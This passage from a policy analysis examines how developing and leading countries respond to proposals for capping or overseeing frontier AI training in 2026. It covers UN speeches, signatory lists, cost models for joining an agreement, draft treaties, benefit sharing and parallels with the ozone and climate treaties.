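Developing countries have made such demands for decades. In 1974 the General Assembly adopted a declaration on a "New International Economic Order" that called for technology transfer and an equal part in solving the world's economic problems. Bangladesh would probably have asked for technology transfer in 2026 even if nobody had proposed slowing AI. These requests show what governments want, but they are weak evidence of how governments would react to restraint.

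#### Türkiye, South Africa and Kenya

President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye said a common legal framework for AI was "long overdue" and called for a UN convention. Of the 11 governments, Türkiye came closest to asking for binding international law. But a convention could contain almost anything, from a ban on certain weapons to a right to buy chips, and a state can support one while hoping it won't include a cap.

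South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said that "Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules", which Wagner or Mottley could also have said. South Africa counts among the supporters of control because its president, Cyril Ramaphosa, signed the September appeal for oversight. President William Ruto of Kenya and Türkiye's foreign minister also signed it.

Kenya had already shown an interest in AI safety in 2024, when it was the only developing country among the founders of an international network of government institutes that test AI models. The trials in Nairobi's clinics indicate that Kenyans also stand to gain a good deal from AI, so a government with high hopes for AI doesn't necessarily oppose oversight.

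### The United States and China

At the Security Council meeting of 23 September, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, argued that AI capabilities must develop in step with people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that countries would get the great benefits of AI only with regulation in place, which reverses the objection that restraint means forgoing those benefits. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report from China's state news agency, summarizes both speeches.

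Nobody gave the Council a specific cap to discuss. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes what the four invited speakers requested:

- Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, wanted a shared way to report incidents and agreements that promote AI that is safe by design.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with common tests and ways to verify promises.
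- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards and said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe.
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face wanted more openness and more open-source AI, so that power would not rest with a few companies or countries.

Altman's condition could stop a training run, but he did not say who would judge the evidence. Amodei had called for a slowdown earlier that month, but his requests to the Council were much milder. Governments that did not comment on a cap may have seen nothing that needed a response.

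The United States rejected a slowdown. Kratsios said that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create a new global structure, according to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026). He told allies and partners that the United States wanted them to share in the benefits. Dunya News reported that President Trump dismissed concerns about AI risks as a "hoax".

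The US government has nevertheless imposed its own limits, including the chip controls on China and the June order to Anthropic. It objects to other countries having a say over American AI and keeps the right to decide which foreigners may use it, even under Kratsios's offer to share the benefits.

Russia took a similar position on sovereignty. Its representative told the Council that each state should decide its own controls on AI, and that international talks should proceed by consensus between governments. Under a consensus rule, any one state can block a cap.

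China presented itself as a defender of developing countries. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said that every state may choose its own AI technology and that exclusive "small circles" harm the development of small and medium-sized countries, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He added that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. In November he opposed "technological barriers" and defended all countries' right to peaceful technology, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

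These are objections to access limits, above all to American export controls, but the Chinese government has also been hostile to a slowdown. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that after Amodei's September essay, the foreign ministry dismissed such proposals as fearmongering meant to preserve American supremacy.

Faisal also relays a South China Morning Post report on a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, two days after Amodei and Altman published new essays on the pace of AI. Gao Wen, who sits on a national committee that advises the Chinese government on AI, said, "Development is paramount." Gong Ke, who heads a research institute on AI strategy, thought evidence and market forces should set the speed of AI development, not a few company chiefs. He recommended treating AI like civil aviation, with strict safety requirements for companies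 but without slowing innovation.

Gao allowed one exception, for systems that can exceed their design or change their own objectives, which is large because it covers much of what supporters of restraint fear. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would cross the boundaries set for it. If Xue is right, a rule limited to such systems could apply too late, and a cautious government would have to act on early signs.

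Gao and Gong are advisers, so their remarks don't commit the government. China also regulates AI quite strictly at home, where companies must pass a security assessment before offering many chatbots to the public. It objects more to slowing down, particularly when American companies suggest it, than to regulation.

Both leading states thus argue that restraint would deny other countries the benefits of AI, and both have AI to sell to those countries. Neither has shown that a cap would hurt Nigeria more than it would hurt OpenAI or DeepSeek. They also cooperate when it suits them, and the Center on International Cooperation mentions a narrow deal on AI incidents that they made outside the UN.

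### Who signed the Call for Control

Finland and Norway launched the appeal for oversight on 21 September, during the same week of UN meetings. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), 22 leaders ask for three things:

1. Companies should follow transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
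2. Governments should coordinate standards, report serious incidents to one another, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore a new institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The signatories don't ask for a training cap or a slower pace. The thresholds in the third point are the closest they come to either, but crossing them would lead only to a meeting. The leaders also promise to address the risks "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". That promise responds, at least in wording, to the complaints from DR Congo and Bangladesh.

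The 22 leaders include two from Finland and the president of the European Commission, which leaves 20 countries. Five of them are developing countries:

| Income group | Countries at launch |
|---|---|
| High | Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, Spain, United Arab Emirates |
| Upper-middle | Kazakhstan, Moldova, South Africa, Türkiye |
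| Lower-middle | Kenya |
| Low | None |

The organizers left the text open to other leaders. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day. Only 6 of the 21 were developing countries, even if we count the newcomer as one.

About 23% of the UN's roughly 64 high-income members signed the appeal at launch, compared with about 4% of the other 129. Part of the difference comes from who organized it. Six of the signatories are Nordic or Baltic countries, which work together on many subjects. Without the eight countries of that region, the high-income rate drops to 16%, still four times the rate among countries that are not high-income.

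A government may be missing from the list because nobody asked it, because its foreign ministry had no one working on AI, or because it wanted the UN to lead instead. A developing country's absence therefore doesn't show that it is less willing to accept control because it has more to lose. France and Britain were also missing at launch, although both had argued for common rules. Kazakhstan signed the Call in September after joining the Shanghai organization in July, so a government can support control and also join a body focused on cooperation and development.

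Signing also placed little burden on the 20 countries, because none is home to a company that builds frontier models. The duty to test would fall mainly on American and Chinese companies, and users elsewhere would lose out only if tests delayed new models. Suppose tests delayed all of AI's benefits by two months. In the WTO's benchmark scenario, a two-year delay costs people in a country with an average income of $1,500 about $16 in 2040, so a two-month delay would cost them about $1.30. Kenya's signature is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a cap lasting years.

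### From Paris to Bridgetown

France gathered a second group in November. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes a shared interest in AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". It commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and lists incident reporting and verification among their priorities. By late November, 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI industry leaders had signed, according to allAfrica.

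President Emmanuel Macron wants to make market access conditional on agreement to the text's principles. A company that refused could not sell its models in the countries that applied the rule. The threat works if those markets are large, as the EU's is. If only Moldova applied the rule, a company might stop selling there, and Moldovans would lose a tool that everyone else kept. Small and poor countries would therefore do better to apply such a rule together with large ones.

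On 23 November Barbados and the UN held their AI safety summit in Bridgetown. Guterres called on UN members to begin talks on a risk management framework that would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models, and support to help every country implement it. He wanted the talks to finish within a year, Xinhua reports, though his term ends in December.

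Guterres came close to endorsing pacing. He said that the evolution of AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety", but also that the aim was not to stop innovation. The two statements are compatible only if safety research keeps up. If it falls behind, the first requires slowing AI development, and Guterres did not say who would order that.

The summit's own text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, is mostly about resources. It urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. Participants proposed regional pools of chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power. Mottley reported that they also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

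The same meeting produced calls for more computing power for developing countries and more control over the most advanced models. A regional pool of computing power that runs existing open-weight models for hospitals and schools is compatible with a cap on frontier training. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, similarly said that AI was in some ways moving "faster than the speed of safety" but needed to spread faster in developing countries. Microsoft sells AI services and would profit from that spread, but a supporter of restraint could agree with both points.

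Mottley said that a government's power to cut off a foreign model in an emergency "has to be a condition of the sale". An importing country that used this power would be limiting its own access. Barbados would give up the benefits while the model was off, but would decide for itself when that was worthwhile.

### What speeches and signatures reveal about binding limits

No government has yet had to choose between a cap on AI training and the benefits it would forgo under one. None of the New Delhi Declaration, the Call for Control, the Paris Call and the Bridgetown text caps training or penalizes a government for breaking a promise. A government could therefore support all four and still refuse a treaty with a numerical cap, or support none and later sign such a treaty because it gets something in return.

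Even countries that vote for a binding treaty may not join it. In July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. None of them had nuclear weapons to give up, but by the end of 2025 fewer than 80 had become parties to the treaty. Countries that hope to build advanced models, such as India, would have to give up more under a cap on AI.

Speeches are also written for particular audiences. A minister who hopes for a capacity-building fund has a reason to stress exclusion, and one whose country depends on American aid or chips has a reason not to attack the White House. Leaders' votes at home may not match their speeches in New York. Nigeria signed the Bletchley warning about catastrophic harm in 2023 and denounced paranoia in 2026. Its views may have changed, or different officials may have written the two texts.

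The record is more useful for showing what governments would ask for in negotiations. Developing countries with otherwise different views, such as Kenya, Bangladesh and India, have demanded wider access or endorsed such demands, and several insist on a role in writing the rules. Five developing countries have also accepted, in principle, mandatory tests and talks about an institution that would watch for dangerous capabilities. An agreement that left out access would probably lose some of this support, and one that consisted only of American and Chinese rules might lose most of it.

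A request for an exemption, a longer deadline or compensation would reveal more about a country's expected losses than any of these speeches. Officials would have to estimate how much their country would lose under the limit, and other governments could question the estimate.

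## Whether uneven costs keep countries out of agreements, and what could bring them in

The objection to restraint ends with the prediction that governments will be less willing to join an agreement if their countries would lose more from a cap on AI. But what a country loses from a cap is not the same as what it loses by signing. If the United States and China stop training stronger models, Malawi won't get those models whether or not it signs.

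### When joining pays

A government that considers only its own country's interests will join if:

*extra safety from its own membership + transfer > extra cost of membership*

The transfer is what other members give the country for joining, such as money, chips or access to models. The extra cost is the country's total loss under the cap minus what it would lose even if it stayed out.

Suppose a country buys its AI abroad and hopes to host foreign data centers. A cap costs it 1.0% of GDP a year in total. It would lose 0.7% even as an outsider, because the companies that sell it AI have stopped improving their models. Joining costs another 0.3%, because it has to turn away data centers for large training runs and pay for inspections. If its own membership brings extra safety worth 0.1%, any transfer above 0.2% makes joining worthwhile. Compensating the country for its whole loss would take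 1.0%, five times that threshold.

The table compares this country with three other invented ones, in percent of GDP a year:

| Country | Total loss | Loss as an outsider | Extra cost of joining | Extra safety from joining | Transfer needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys its AI abroad and hopes to host data centers | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Buys its AI abroad and has no such hopes | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
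| Builds its own models, some way behind the leaders | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Leading state | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The country that loses most from the cap needs no transfer to get it to join, because it can't avoid the loss by staying out. Many of the poorest countries are probably in this position. If a cap delayed a malaria vaccine, children there would die waiting for it whether or not their governments had joined. Those governments would have a strong reason to argue against a cap, but little reason to refuse to join once the leading countries had adopted one.

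A leading state can avoid the whole loss by staying out, because then nothing caps its companies. Nobody is likely to pay it 0.6% of GDP to join, which for the United States would be more than $180 billion a year. Its leaders' beliefs about the risk matter more than any offer, because the leaders would join without payment if they came to value the extra safety at more than 1.0% of GDP.

Governments also act on principle and out of loyalty to allies. India stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty even though this considerably set back its nuclear power programme, so a country with little to lose by signing might still refuse a treaty it finds insulting.

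### Free-riding and leakage

A country can want an agreement to exist and still prefer to stay out of it. Suppose the cap gives the country in the table's first row safety worth 2.0% of GDP, even if it doesn't join. As an outsider, it would lose 0.7% and come out 1.3% ahead. As a member, it would get safety worth 2.1%, lose 1.0% and come out only 1.1% ahead. So it would rather stay out and benefit from other countries' restraint, which economists call free-riding. If every country reasons this way, no agreement forms.

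Countries outside an agreement might profit if companies that can't train large models at home move their data centers there. This is called leakage, a term from climate policy, where factories can move to countries without carbon limits. In most economic models of climate policy, roughly 5% to 30% of the emissions a group of countries cuts reappear elsewhere, which weakens the policy but leaves most of its benefit. Leakage could undermine an AI agreement much more, because a single dangerous model trained outside it might harm everyone.

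How long a cap would hold depends on who joins. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, has published a draft treaty with an explanation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone elsewhere caught up.

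These guesses are rough, but they can be used to value a country's membership by how much longer the cap would last if it joined. China's membership adds about a year and a half, while Kenya's adds nothing unless somebody would otherwise train a frontier model there. By the same guesses, the United States and China could gain the "year or two" that Amodei hopes for without any developing country's help, but a ten-year cap would require almost every country that can obtain large numbers of chips to join.

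A country outside an agreement could build a data center quickly if it had the chips. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took around four months, and that the fastest planned one of a gigawatt or more would take 12 months. Getting the chips is harder, because the companies that make the most advanced ones, and the memory and machinery they require, are mostly in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. All of these are rich, so resentment in poorer countries would not by itself deprive an agreement of its main means of enforcement, which is control of the chip supply.

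Some developing countries still matter for leakage. A company looking for somewhere to train a forbidden model would consider India or the Malaysian state of Johor before Malawi. India has the engineers, as well as plans for very large data centers, and Johor has quickly become one of Asia's main places to build them.

Most other developing countries matter for votes and legitimacy. Roughly two-thirds of the UN's members are not high-income countries, and the General Assembly needs a two-thirds majority for decisions on peace and security. Its resolutions on such matters don't bind states, but a cap would be harder to enforce if most of the world had voted against it. Customs officers might search less carefully for smuggled chips if they saw the cap as a scheme to keep their country poor.

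### What people in richer and poorer countries want

Voters could make joining easier or harder. In an October 2026 poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Comparable numbers from poorer countries are hard to find, and Finke notes that data on public support for limiting AI is sparse in most countries. The comparison therefore has to rely on questions about people's hopes and fears for AI and their views on regulation.

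People in poorer countries mostly seem more hopeful about AI than people in richer ones. In a UN survey, about 70% of people in countries with low or medium human development expected AI to raise productivity within a year (*Developing nations expect AI productivity boost soon, UN finds*, The Star, 2025). A Gallup poll of 37 countries found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of them (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) describes high levels of worry in Western countries. In a Pew Research Center poll, also of 37 countries, more people expected AI to destroy jobs than to create them, and this view was more common in high-income countries than in middle-income ones (Southern, 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*).

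Income doesn't fully explain how concerned people are about AI. In an earlier Pew Research Center survey, about half of adults in Brazil were more concerned than excited about AI, as were about half in the United States and Italy. In South Korea the share was only 16%, close to the 19% that Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports for India, a much poorer country.

People can also be hopeful about AI and want rules for it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries about AI regulation. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies had control, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features separately so they could measure the effect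 of each. Respondents chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, a difference about four times as large as either of the other features made.

Support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States and lowest in India and South Africa, where it was still substantial. The preference for safety over innovation was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. In China it was too small to distinguish from chance. This fits the idea that people in poorer countries are more reluctant to give up AI's benefits, but the difference is one of degree, since Indians also preferred safety to innovation.

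Respondents in Brazil, India, South Africa, Germany and Britain preferred international rules to national ones. Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference, although China and the United States are the two countries an agreement most needs.

Lundgren and Tallberg asked about AI in workplaces, policing and war, not about slowing its development. An Indian who wants rules for police cameras might still oppose a cap on new models. The survey company recruits people online, so the results are weak evidence of what Indians or South Africans without internet access think.

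### What benefit sharing could offer

Benefit sharing means that leading AI states give other countries access to AI, compute, money or skills, often in return for their joining an agreement. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes three ways to do this. Leading states could share what developers need to build AI, such as chips, data and skilled people; access to finished models; or money, for example through a fund that companies pay into from their profits.

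An offer can persuade a country to join an agreement only if members can withhold it from outsiders. They can't withhold open-weight models, which anyone can download, or ordinary access to chatbots such as ChatGPT, which companies already offer in most countries. One challenge Dennis and colleagues list is that sharing AI may be redundant if markets spread it anyway. Large numbers of chips, early access to restricted models and grants would be better inducements.

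Members may also have moral reasons not to withhold some kinds of help. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting immediately with low-risk help, such as basic digital infrastructure and AI tools for development. If a donor refused to connect a village to the internet until its government signed an AI treaty, it would punish the villagers for a decision they didn't make.

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone is morally entitled to benefit from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to create it. Its example is the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s. They kept the forceps secret for more than three generations to protect their business, while women and babies elsewhere died in difficult births. If people are owed such benefits, governments shouldn't use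 them as bargaining chips.

The argument is strongest for essential goods, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that many ordinary uses of AI may not yet be necessary for meeting human rights. Donors could therefore give basic tools to clinics and schools unconditionally, and reserve technology that is safe only under inspection for countries that join the agreement. Safety alone is a reason to attach conditions to a shipment of 5,000 advanced chips, but not to a tuberculosis screening tool.

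Competition between the leading states could undermine any such bargain. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, point out that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences how AI's benefits spread. A government that can get chips from the United States or models from China without accepting a cap has little reason to accept one. Benefit sharing would therefore work much better as an inducement once both the United States and China had joined.

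Transfers to poorer countries need not be prohibitively expensive. Low- and lower-middle-income countries together produce roughly $9 trillion a year. Giving each of them 0.2% of its GDP would cost $18 billion, about 2% of what the largest American AI companies expect to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. That is also about a twelfth of all official development aid in 2024, and rich countries have been cutting aid since then.

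### Rewards and penalties in draft treaties

MIRI's draft relies more on pressure. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join once they understand the danger and see the United States and China lead the way. They suggest offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and imposing economic sanctions on countries that stay out if those benefits aren't enough. Those countries would also lose access to AI chips.

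Such a penalty works by raising a country's loss from staying out. In the first example, suppose a ban on chip sales raised that loss from 0.7% of GDP to 1.2%. The country would then join without a transfer, since membership costs 1.0% and brings a little extra safety. But it would be 0.2% of GDP worse off than if it had stayed out and faced no penalty. Without the penalty, it would have needed a transfer of exactly that size to join, so the penalty secures its membership at the poorer country's own expense.

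The draft also gives most countries little say, so Pakistan's complaint about gatekeeping would fully apply. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would set policy, and either country could veto its decisions. The council could add members or invite other countries to its debates. Bangladesh would owe no dues, because council members would fund the regular budget, but it would also have no vote on the council.

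The cap is far stricter than one near the late-2026 frontier would be. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, and according to Scher and colleagues, training the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took about four to five times that many. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train new ones with that much computation, and the draft also restricts research that would make smaller training runs more powerful. The forgone benefits would therefore be larger than under a cap near the frontier, and would include some of the cheaper models that poor countries could otherwise expect.

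Developers could still adapt existing models to local languages. A common rule of thumb is:

*training calculations = 6 × parameters × tokens*

Training an existing 8-billion-parameter model further on 200 billion tokens (word fragments) of Indonesian or Swahili takes about 10²² calculations, just below the level at which the draft requires approval and monitoring. Doing the same with a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10²², which would need approval but stays under the draft's limit of 10²³ for further training of older models.

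Small users would also be exempt from inspection. The draft requires monitored facilities only for clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen of these chips would have to run for about five years to reach the banned level, so a hospital or university could keep that many without causing concern.

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found three kinds of incentive: joint research laboratories, benefit sharing and trade restrictions. They consider benefit sharing and trade the most promising. In one proposal, an international organization would certify countries that enforce safety standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. The review cites research that found treaties more effective when they dealt with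 trade or finance and had ways to enforce their terms.

Certification could exclude countries that want to comply. A government needs engineers and inspectors to enforce a standard, and many governments have almost none. The review mentions a proposal for regional AI safety institutes, which could do the technical work for several countries at once. Without such support, a poor country might lose access to AI products because it couldn't afford a regulator.

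The proposals in the review also start regulating at very different levels of training compute, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a factor of 10,000. A finance minister can't estimate the cost of joining until negotiators choose a limit. Scholefield and colleagues' own proposal would let developers exceed the limit if public auditors were satisfied that the model was safe, so other countries could still get the model's benefits, perhaps after a delay.

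An end date is easier to offer than money. A poor country loses more under a cap as the things that complement AI improve there, so a promise that the cap won't last indefinitely is worth more to it than its losses in the first years suggest. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organization would set conditions for raising the limit, and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. However, companies might spend the final years preparing to race ahead as soon as the limit expires.

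### Regional computing centers and capacity funds

Guterres asked in New Delhi for a $3 billion fund to build AI capacity in developing countries. The fund could pay for regional pools of computing power like those discussed at Bridgetown. If all of it went to chips at $30,000 each, it would buy 100,000, or 5,000 for each of 20 regional centers, leaving nothing for buildings, electricity or staff. The whole fund is less than $1 for each person in low- and lower-middle-income countries.

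Owning chips is an expensive way to help patients. The chips for one such center would cost $150 million, enough to pay for almost 4 billion consultations at the 4 cents per patient that the Nairobi clinics' tool cost to run. But a regional center that runs open-weight models is safe from shutdowns like that of Claude Fable 5, and governments may reasonably pay extra for that security.

Shared regional centers would reward countries for joining and could also make a cap easier to enforce. Inspectors can watch one large facility more easily than hundreds of small ones, and members could make further chip deliveries depend on those inspections. The countries would still have to agree on where to build each center, and the host could seize the chips in a crisis.

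### The ozone treaty and the climate agreements

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were useful in refrigerators and spray cans but destroy the ozone layer. Rich countries had produced most of them, but nearly every developing country eventually agreed to give them up. China and India, which together had more than a third of the world's people, were just beginning to buy refrigerators in large numbers and at first refused to join.

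Developing countries with low CFC use got ten extra years to meet the Montreal Protocol's targets. In 1990 the members added a Multilateral Fund to pay the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, such as converting a refrigerator factory to another coolant. The fund covers the extra cost a country weighs when deciding whether to join, not everything it might lose. It started with $160 million for three years, and members promised up to $80 million more if China and India joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

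The treaty also penalized countries that stayed out by banning members from trading CFCs with them, which made staying out less attractive for any country that relied on imports. Developing countries had as many seats as rich ones on the committee that ran the fund, and neither group could outvote the other. By 2009 every UN member had joined. Countries have eliminated about 99% of the controlled ozone-depleting substances, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by around 2040.

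Climate negotiators have had more trouble with both duties and money:

| | Montreal Protocol (1987) | Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Paris Agreement (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties of developing countries | Similar targets, with extra time | No binding emission targets | Pledges that each country sets for itself |
| Money | A fund for agreed extra costs | Mainly sales of carbon credits | Large promises, with disputes over what counts |
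| Penalty for outsiders | Trade ban | None | None |
| Participation | Every UN member | The US never ratified, and Canada left | Nearly every country, but the US left twice |

Exempting poorer countries from emissions limits made the Kyoto Protocol easy for them to join, but it helped keep the United States out. In 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that set limits for rich countries without also setting them for developing ones. American senators would probably object even more to an AI cap that exempted China, though an exemption for Malawi would matter much less.

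Climate finance shows that promises can cause resentment even when donors say they have kept them. In 2009 rich countries promised to provide $100 billion a year by 2020. By the OECD's count they first reached the target in 2022, but much of the money was loans. Oxfam estimated the true value at about a third of the total or less, counting only the money that actually addressed climate change and valuing loans by how much borrowers saved compared with market rates. In 2024 rich countries agreed to lead efforts to raise $300 billion a year by 2035, and India's negotiator rejected the sum as far too small.

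The ozone treaty is the better model for AI, but it had advantages that a cap on AI would lack. Chemical companies developed substitutes for the banned chemicals, so people in Delhi could still get refrigerators. A cap on AI offers no substitute for a future agent that could do a doctor's work. Accountants could also estimate the cost of converting a factory, but the benefits of a model that nobody has trained can only be guessed. A government could therefore exaggerate its loss, and the donors compensating it would have no good way to check its claim.

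A grace period would also have to work differently. Letting small users keep using CFCs for ten more years did limited damage because harm to the ozone layer depended on total emissions worldwide. If the danger from AI is that a single model escapes control, letting a developing country exceed the ceiling for ten years could defeat the agreement's purpose. Negotiators could still give poorer countries more time for other duties, such as registering chips or setting up a safety institute.

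### Why an offer might fail

A government will discount a promise of aid that it doesn't trust. If it needs 0.2% of GDP to join but thinks there is only a 50% chance that donors will pay, it will ask for 0.4%. It would help if donors paid in advance, endowed a fund or delivered chips up front. But donors worry that a country will take the chips and leave the agreement, so both sides may prefer to exchange small instalments of aid for small steps towards compliance.

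Sharing could also spread dangerous capabilities. Dennis and colleagues warn that wider access to AI could help people misuse it or intensify competition between developers. The risk from a regional computing center depends on the cap. A center with 5,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed could do 10²⁴ calculations in about six days, so it would need constant monitoring under MIRI's draft. Matching the compute behind Grok 4 would take it about eight years. A looser cap therefore leaves far more room for sharing chips than a strict one, under which even a modest center is a potential threat.

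Sharing access to models over the internet is less risky than sharing chips or weights, because the provider can watch for misuse and cut off an attacker, but it makes the recipient dependent on the provider. Dennis and colleagues note that powerful states could use benefit sharing to coerce weaker ones, for example by threatening to withdraw it before an unrelated UN vote. A joint board like the one that runs the ozone fund could make such threats harder to carry out.

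Access to AI also can't replace the other things a country needs to benefit from it, such as electricity, trained teachers and working courts. A donor who counts a free AI tutor at full price will therefore overstate the transfer to a country where many schools lack electricity. The World Bank and its partners have sought at least $90 billion to connect 300 million Africans to electricity, or about $300 each. At that rate, Guterres's $3 billion would connect 10 million people. Aid for power lines might still be the best offer to a country like DR Congo, because electricity has benefits that don't depend on AI. Trained teachers and working courts take much longer to develop, however much money donors provide.

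Some losses from a cap may be impossible to compensate in kind, since no fund can buy a vaccine that nobody has discovered. But donors could save lives in other ways. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that programmes such as distributing mosquito nets save a life for very roughly $5,000. In the earlier example of a delayed malaria vaccine, the expected loss was 30,000 lives. Saving that many people at GiveWell's estimate would cost about $150 million. The cost per life would rise as the cheapest opportunities ran out, and the people saved would not be the same people who died waiting for the vaccine.
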